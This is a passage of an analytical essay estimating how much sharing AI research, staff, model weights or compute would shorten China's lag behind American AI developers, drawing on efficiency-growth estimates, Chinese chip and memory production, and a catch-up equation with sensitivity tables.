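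Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated that algorithms had become about 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. They attributed 88 per cent of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that work better at scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. For a very small training run, the total gain might have been only 20-fold. They concluded that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute.

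For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, though, the difference is modest. On these figures, ten times the compute multiplies the total gain by about 2.3 on average. A developer with a tenth of the 2023 budget would therefore have gained about 1,450-fold instead of 3,360-fold, or 90 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. These figures are also extrapolated from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that the results extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute those experiments used.

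The effect on discovery may be larger. An idea that works only at scale can look useless in a small test, so a laboratory with few chips may reject it or never learn whether it works. Such a laboratory would gain a good deal from a list of the ideas that had worked for the leader at full scale, because it lacks the chips to compile one itself.

### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that efficiency probably cannot make up for such a difference. An efficiency technique can close the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute much more than the one with more, and most techniques help both. The leaders can also use their extra compute to run more experiments.

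Epoch AI's writer called the evidence limited and did not rule out that a follower could catch up. The best reason to doubt the argument is that learning about a breakthrough can help a follower as much as having many more chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as ten times the pre-training compute would have, though these models cost more to run. DeepSeek worked out the idea within four months of OpenAI's announcement. A shortage of chips may even encourage such ideas, since a laboratory that trains small models loses less when a risky design fails.

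Once both sides have a breakthrough, it makes everyone's compute more efficient, so the side with more chips is ahead again by about as much as before. A laboratory with less compute could overtake the leader by keeping a breakthrough secret, but Chinese developers have mostly published theirs.

Whether the remaining gap matters depends partly on what people want from a model. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that a developer with much less compute eventually catches up on any measure that has a ceiling. They imagine one software engineer who gives a model tasks of a few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible. This engineer will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. A second engineer wants to delegate the longest task the model can manage. Task length has no ceiling, so this engineer will go on preferring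 the model with more compute. A follower with few chips could therefore catch up on most of today's benchmarks and still be behind on the most difficult work.

### What seven months of know-how is worth

One can convert know-how into chips by assuming that the follower uses the methods the leader used seven months ago, the average Chinese lag. If efficiency grows by a factor $g$ each year, seven months of progress multiply it by $g^{7/12}$. Because efficiency and compute multiply each other, a logarithmic scale shows how much of a tenfold compute gap this would offset:

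$$\text{share of the gap} = \frac{\log g^{7/12}}{\log 10}$$

If $g$ is 3, the leader's latest know-how has the same effect as 1.9 times the compute, which closes 28 per cent of a tenfold gap. If $g$ is 10, it has the same effect as 3.8 times the compute, which closes 58 per cent. In the earlier example, the model with a tenth of the compute scored 71 per cent when the leader's scored 85. The leader's latest know-how would raise that score to about 76 per cent if $g$ is 3 and 80 per cent if $g$ is 10.

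Nobody knows $g$ precisely. The usual threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pre-training. In February 2026, Epoch AI tried to account for later training as well, and its best guess was tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The newest estimate is from October, when Tadepalli (2026) pooled four studies in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and arrived at about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli was mainly interested in how fast models are getting cheaper to run, which may differ from how fast they are getting cheaper to train. His main source, *The Price of Progress* (2025), inferred a rate of about threefold from the falling prices of open models.

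*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of AI, gives the highest estimate. It looks at the least compute that any model has needed to match a level of performance others had already reached. This measure is in some ways the right one for a follower, but some of the gain probably comes from distillation, which Chinese developers already use. The small experiments that Dwarkesh Podcast describes give the lowest figure.

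| Source | Yearly growth in efficiency | Seven months are worth | Share of a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57 times | 1.3 times the compute | 11% |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 23% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.9 times | 28% |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 3.8 times | 58% |
| MIRI | 60 times | 10.9 times | 104% |

The range of 1.9 to 3.8 agrees fairly well with the range of 1.9 to 4.6 that the regression implies for OpenAI and DeepSeek, though both are based on weak data.

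The follower's know-how may not be as old as its lag, because the lag already includes the effect of having fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency triples, the leader's effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, or about 4.6-fold in seven months. A follower with a tenth of the compute and seven-month-old methods would be 19-fold behind, which is a lag of nearly 14 months, about twice the actual lag.

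Part of the assumption must therefore be wrong. Perhaps the gap in compute used for training runs is much smaller than the gap in total spending; a training gap of about 2.4-fold would fit the numbers. Or the follower's methods may be more recent than its models' scores suggest, thanks to papers, distillation and its own research.

With tenfold efficiency growth, the shortage of chips alone would explain a lag of about seven months, leaving no lag in know-how for sharing to remove. A high growth rate makes each month of know-how worth more, but it also means the follower is probably missing fewer months of it. So if the compute gap is tenfold, the figures of 28 and 58 per cent are probably too high.

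### China's chips in 2026

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so a fairer comparison counts H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same peak speed. By that measure, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much compute. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100.

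These figures show how small China's own chip supply is. They do not give the ratio of computing power between Chinese and American laboratories, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, describes an operational Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly the scale of the data centre xAI built in Memphis two years earlier. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

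An Ascend chip is probably less useful in practice than its peak speed suggests, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented.

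The chip limit is easing. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips.

Software is also where know-how comes closest to replacing hardware. In one test that Epoch AI cites, switching the program used to run models on the same rack of Nvidia chips raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 word fragments a second per chip. A Chinese laboratory that learned how to get such gains from Ascend chips would in effect have several times as many chips. But American code is tuned to Nvidia chips, so Chinese engineers may learn more from working with Huawei on the faults in its chips.

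Imports could increase China's computing power faster than Huawei can. The United States restricts which chips companies may sell to China, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns against loosening the rules for Nvidia's H200. Exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, there is no limit on how many chips a customer may use remotely, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The companies that rent them out do not publish how much they rent to China. Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless sellers have to identify their customers.

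These gaps in the record affect any estimate of what sharing is worth. If rented and smuggled chips are plentiful, the compute gap is smaller than Huawei's output suggests, and shared know-how would bring the follower closer to the frontier. Epoch AI suspects the overall compute gap has not changed much and that this is why the lag has been fairly steady. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese production. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that American and Chinese AI may be moving further apart.

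### Chipmaking as a know-how problem

China has too few chips largely because it lacks some of the know-how to make them. AI laboratories could not share this know-how, because the people who have it work for chip factories and the companies that supply their machines.

Lithography uses light to print a circuit's pattern onto silicon. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies will probably not have their own until after 2030. SMIC, the country's leading chip factory operator, uses older machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes. It fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

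SMIC's engineers have evidently found a good way around the missing machines, much as the Soviet engineers did when they could not roll aluminium to the B-29's thickness. But every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error. Errors matter more on big chips, because a single defect can ruin one. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, but with the same density of defects, only 12 per cent of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would. This is probably why Huawei built the Ascend 950 from smaller pieces of silicon than its predecessor.

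The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently seems to limit production of Huawei's Ascend chips more than SMIC's output of processors does. HBM consists of stacks of thin memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC's advanced production lines could make tens of millions of Ascend processor pieces a year if they made nothing else. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks in 2024 before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips it expects this year, only 240,000 use HBM made in China, and about half use a slower type of memory.

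CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is about two generations behind in HBM. Samsung could buy much of what it lacked when it entered the memory business, but CXMT faces controls on some equipment, including the machines that fill the vertical connections between layers with copper. Even so, the number of silicon wafers it starts each month for HBM should rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, and more of the finished stacks should work as its staff gain experience. In 2026, Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, a ratio Epoch AI expects to fall to 11 by 2028.

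Huawei's processors are falling further behind Nvidia's even as Chinese memory improves. Nvidia gets 2.7 times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory in 2026, and Epoch AI expects 9 times as much by 2028. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Nvidia's lead in total output therefore falls from about 200-fold to 100-fold, much less than the progress in memory would suggest.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack processors on top of each other, which would pack in more transistors without better lithography. The plan draws on skills Chinese firms already have. They have assembled and packaged chips for decades, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds layers of silicon in a similar way. Export controls also cover few of the machines needed. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small, run cool and sell in the tens of millions, so its engineers can learn from many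 failures that each cost little. Its stacked Ascend chips are due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made with a denser process.

Even rapid learning would leave a large gap for some years. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that China's HBM wafer starts grow 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

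## Estimates of how much sharing would speed up the follower

Published estimates of how much time China would gain from American AI know-how range from a few months to several years. They differ partly because some assume that the United States has stopped advancing and others assume that it continues. Few specify how many chips China has.

### Published estimates

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the boldest estimate, that theft or leakage of algorithmic insights could "compress years of AI progress" for an adversary, but they give no number and did not try to measure what any particular theft would do. A follower six months behind can hardly gain years, because it cannot learn more than the leader knows. The phrase makes more sense if it refers to the time the follower would need to make the same progress by itself. At a fifth of the leader's speed, a follower working alone would need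 30 months to do what took the leader six. But Chinese developers do not work alone, and they would get much of that know-how anyway through papers, distillation and people who change jobs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that stealing American laboratories' secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He put growth in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year, so a tenfold advantage is roughly two years of progress. His estimate therefore depends on his expectation that American laboratories would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. The actual lag has averaged seven months, and at threefold growth seven months of know-how is worth only 1.9 times the compute. Either Aschenbrenner overestimated the lead or the secrets leaked, as he warned they would within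 two years, but the lag alone is not enough to tell which.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a fictional American company uses its model Agent-1 to make algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. China could speed up its own research by nearly 50 per cent by stealing the model's weights. The scenario attributes only about half of AI progress to algorithms, so China's total progress would speed up by about a quarter. The estimate is a judgment about a model that is good at AI research. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would do little for China.

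In the scenario, China also has plenty of chips. By the time it steals a later model, in early 2027, its main computing site holds 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, about as much as *AI 2027* gives a single top American laboratory. A follower with fewer chips could run fewer copies of the stolen model, so it would get less research done.

The scenario gives no separate figure for the effect of stolen secrets. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects China to remain about six months behind until it steals the weights, even though American companies barely protect their algorithmic secrets. The six-month lag therefore already includes the effect of leaked secrets.

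In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It attributes the extra time to China's reliance on distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America, which account for much of its progress. This estimate too is a judgment, made to work out how long the United States could slow down on its own. It concerns a leader that stops, so it bears on sharing only indirectly. A follower that would need twice its lag to catch up once the leader stops must already be learning a great deal from the leader.

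*Agreements Have a Clock* takes the 12 months as an input but calculates its results for other followers with its model. Gan keeps the lag at six months and makes the follower less dependent on diffusion, with enough research of its own to keep pace. This follower catches a halted leader in 9.1 months when diffusion supplies 61 per cent of its progress instead of 81, and in 7.6 months when diffusion supplies 41 per cent. A follower with the leader's compute needs 4.4 months.

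The 4.4 months is not an estimate of what sharing would do, because Gan assumes no diffusion in that case. The catch-up time without diffusion is

$$T = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left(1 + \frac{1 - e^{-\gamma L}}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the lag in months, $\kappa$ is the follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's, and $\gamma$ is the monthly growth rate of both sides' capacity. Capacity doubles every year, and with equal compute $\kappa$ is 1. The follower covers six months of the leader's progress in 4.4 months because it has more chips now than the leader had when it did the same work.

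If four times the compute doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, a follower with half the leader's compute needs 6 months to draw level after the leader stops. A follower with a quarter needs 8 months, and one with a tenth needs a little over 11. Without diffusion, the last two could not have stayed six months behind while the leader was still advancing. But even if the follower with a tenth of the compute lost all access to American research on the day the leader stopped, it would draw level within a year, which suggests that 12 months is on the long side for a national effort.

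A follower can also overtake a halted leader and then lose the lead. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader waits for three years while the follower advances in secret. The follower passes the leader after 12 months but then has nobody to learn from, and the leader restarts and still reaches superhuman AI first.

### What five kinds of sharing would do

None of these estimates covers a leader that shares its research and keeps advancing. The catch-up equation can give one if we apply it to the earlier example, in which the follower's own research runs at a fifth of the leader's speed. Without sharing, the follower stays six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

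| Package | What changes in the equation | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| One-off release of papers and code | The gap ($G$) shrinks once, by 1 to 3 months | The stolen description of the American atomic bomb |
| Continuing access to research | Diffusion ($d$) becomes 1.33 to 2 times as fast | East Germany's two decades of spying |
| Continuing access and exchanged staff | Diffusion as above, and own research ($a$) 10 to 50% faster | Britain's 1958 nuclear agreement with the United States |
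| Model weights, once | The gap drops to between 2 months and nothing, and own research becomes up to 25% faster | Chinese steel plants that got Soviet machines without training |
| Continuing access and equal compute | Diffusion as above, and own research at 0.63 to 1 times the leader's speed | Meta, which had the chips and hired the know-how |

The sizes of these changes are judgments. The range for the one-off release is the one to three months that full instructions might have saved DeepSeek in reproducing OpenAI's first reasoning model. The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI told senior American officials before the model's launch that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, and this proved about right. An archive would cover many more techniques, but the follower would soon have learned some of them anyway and could not test them all at once.

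The estimated speedup from continuing access depends on how much algorithmic progress already leaks to China. Plan A's designers guess that about two-thirds would leak under full transparency. Access would then make diffusion about a third faster if half of algorithmic progress already reaches China, and about twice as fast if only a third does.

The value of exchanged staff is harder to estimate. General Motors gained little from its joint factory with Toyota, whereas Meta improved quickly after hiring from its rivals. Meta also spent far more on chips in the same period, so the 50 per cent in the high case may be too high.

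When a laboratory shares model weights, the low case allows for it sharing its released model while using a better one internally, as Anthropic used Mythos Preview for about two months. The high case adds the faster research described in *AI 2027*.

How much equal compute would speed up the follower depends on how large its shortage is now. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China has 14 per cent, a ratio of about five. The ratio between individual companies can exceed ten. Under Gan's assumption, ten times the chips would make the follower's own research 3.2 times as fast, or 0.63 of the leader's speed. In the high case, the follower would match the leader's speed.

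The results are in months. "Low" means that the follower gains little from the package, and "high" that it gains a lot.

| Package | Lag after a year (low) | Lag after a year (high) | Catch-up time if the leader then stops (low) | Catch-up time (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12 | 12 |
| One-off release | 5.8 | 5.4 | 12 | 11.5 |
| Continuing access | 4.7 | 3.1 | 9 | 6 |
| Access and staff | 4.6 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
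| Model weights | 5.2 | 4.5 | 11 | 9 |
| Access and equal compute | 2.5 | 0.2 | 3 | Less than 0.5 |

Continuing access shortens the follower's lag by 1.3 to 2.9 months in the first year. In those 12 months the follower makes 13.3 to 14.9 months' worth of progress, so it moves 11 to 24 per cent faster than it would have without access. After that it soon slows to the leader's speed again, but remains a few months closer than before.

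Model weights help the follower most on the first day, when they bring it level with the leader or to within two months of it. A year later most of that benefit is gone, because the leader has advanced and the follower still cannot build the next model as quickly. The benefit of the Soviet-built machines in the Chinese steel plants faded in much the same way, but more slowly.

The one-off release looks even less useful when training time is included. In the three months that a training run might take, the follower would have learned roughly a third of the released material without help. A follower with continuing access can begin training on the day of a discovery, at the same time as the leader.

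Exchanging staff hardly changes the lag but shortens the catch-up time by up to a month and a half, because the follower's own research matters most once the leader has stopped.

In the equation, diffusion works as well with few chips as with many, so the results for continuing access need a separate check. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, better methods account for about 42 per cent of progress on a logarithmic scale. A follower whose methods are six months old could then gain at most about 2.5 months from the newest ones, or 3.6 months if efficiency grows tenfold a year. The high results for continuing access, with and without staff, therefore require efficiency to grow faster than threefold a year. With the usual threefold figure, a gain of one to two and a half months seems more realistic. The result for equal compute may be too low, because the equation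 counts only the faster research that more chips allow and leaves out the larger training run they would also make possible straight away.

The precedents give some reason to expect slower gains. Britain needed three years to bring its version of an American warhead into service, even with the designers' help, and East Germany's spying only kept its gap from widening. AI code should be quicker to use than what either country obtained, because a follower that already has suitable chips needs no new factory. A laboratory would still need time to adapt the code to different hardware and retrain its staff, and the equation leaves out that time.

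### What would change the estimate

These results can be tested with a middle case in which continuing access makes diffusion 50% faster, eventually reducing the lag to 4 months and the catch-up time to 8 months. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows where the follower ends up with sharing.

| Assumption | Lag with sharing (months) | Catch-up time with sharing (months) |
|---|---|---|
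| Middle case | 4.0 | 8 |
| AI doubles the leader's speed | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| Know-how from the follower makes the leader 10% faster | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| The follower halves its own research | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| The follower's own research runs at half the leader's speed | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 60% of the leader's progress already reaches the follower | 5.4 | 11 |
| 20% already reaches the follower | 1.8 | 3.5 |

**The leader's AI speeds up its research.** In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that AI was giving frontier laboratories perhaps noticeable but not game-changing gains, and expected this to change within a few years. In *AI 2027*, a later model triples the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms are half of all progress, the leader's total speed doubles. Without sharing, the lag would then be nearly 7 months and the catch-up time about 17. Sharing would save almost 6 months of catch-up time instead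 of 4, because the leader would have more discoveries to share. But this assumes that the follower can absorb twice as much new work each month, and it may not have enough staff or chips to do so.

**Knowledge flows back to the leader.** If the leader benefits from half of what the follower discovers, it moves 10 per cent faster, which barely affects the lag. But if the follower's own research runs at half the leader's speed, and the leader still benefits from half of it, the lag settles at 4.8 months and the follower loses about 40 per cent of its gain from sharing. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because Chinese developers already publish much of their best work and American laboratories can read it now.

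**The follower cuts its own research.** A government or company with free access to better results might see little point in paying for its own research. If it halves that research, the lag shortens but catch-up time hardly falls, as in the earlier espionage example. If it halves its research when diffusion has risen by only a third, catching up takes 13 months, a month longer than if the leader had shared nothing.

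A follower with stronger research has more to lose by cutting it, so sharing could leave such a follower further behind than before. For example, if a follower whose own research runs at half the leader's speed gets the same one-third increase in diffusion but then halves its research, its lag grows from 6 months to nearly 7.

The strength of the follower's own research does not affect the lag in the middle case, because a stronger follower that is also six months behind must be learning more slowly from the leader. It does affect the catch-up time, which falls to 5.5 months if the follower's research runs at half the leader's speed. Half the leader's speed may be closer to the truth than a fifth, because the national compute shares of 74 and 14 per cent imply a little over two-fifths if research speed depends on compute as Gan assumes.

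Gan also shows how small changes affect the catch-up time once the leader has stopped. For a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, a 10 per cent change in either its own research or diffusion changes that time by about 0.6 months. For the stronger follower, a change in its own research affects the catch-up time more than twice as much as the same change in diffusion.

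The estimate depends most on how much of the leader's algorithmic progress already reaches the follower. If 60 per cent does, full transparency adds little and the lag falls only to 5.4 months. If 20 per cent does, the equation gives a lag of 1.8 months, although the shortage of chips would probably keep it above 2.4 months. In the other tests, the lag changes by half a month or less.

Opinions differ widely on how much American AI research leaks to China. *Situational Awareness* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". Dean guessed more specifically that about 2,000 people at the leading American company would have access to more than a tenth of its most important recent findings through 2026, and that about 1 per cent of them would be passing secrets to China. That would be 20 informants, but his only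 evidence was the number of spies in the wartime atomic bomb project. The AI Futures Project accepts that the case for American companies opening their research without a deal depends on whether Chinese companies would steal it anyway.

Theft as complete as Andreessen describes seems unlikely, because Chinese laboratories still use most of their compute on experiments, many of which they could have skipped if they had the leader's results. If he were right, sharing would add almost nothing except people who could explain the files, and the remaining lag of about six months would come from chips, training time and the difficulty of using the stolen files.

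American laboratories could narrow the range by comparing the dates when they discovered their unpublished techniques with the dates when the same techniques appeared in Chinese developers' detailed technical reports. This would show how long such techniques take to appear in China. It would not show whether Chinese researchers stole them or worked them out independently, but that difference hardly matters for estimating what sharing would add.
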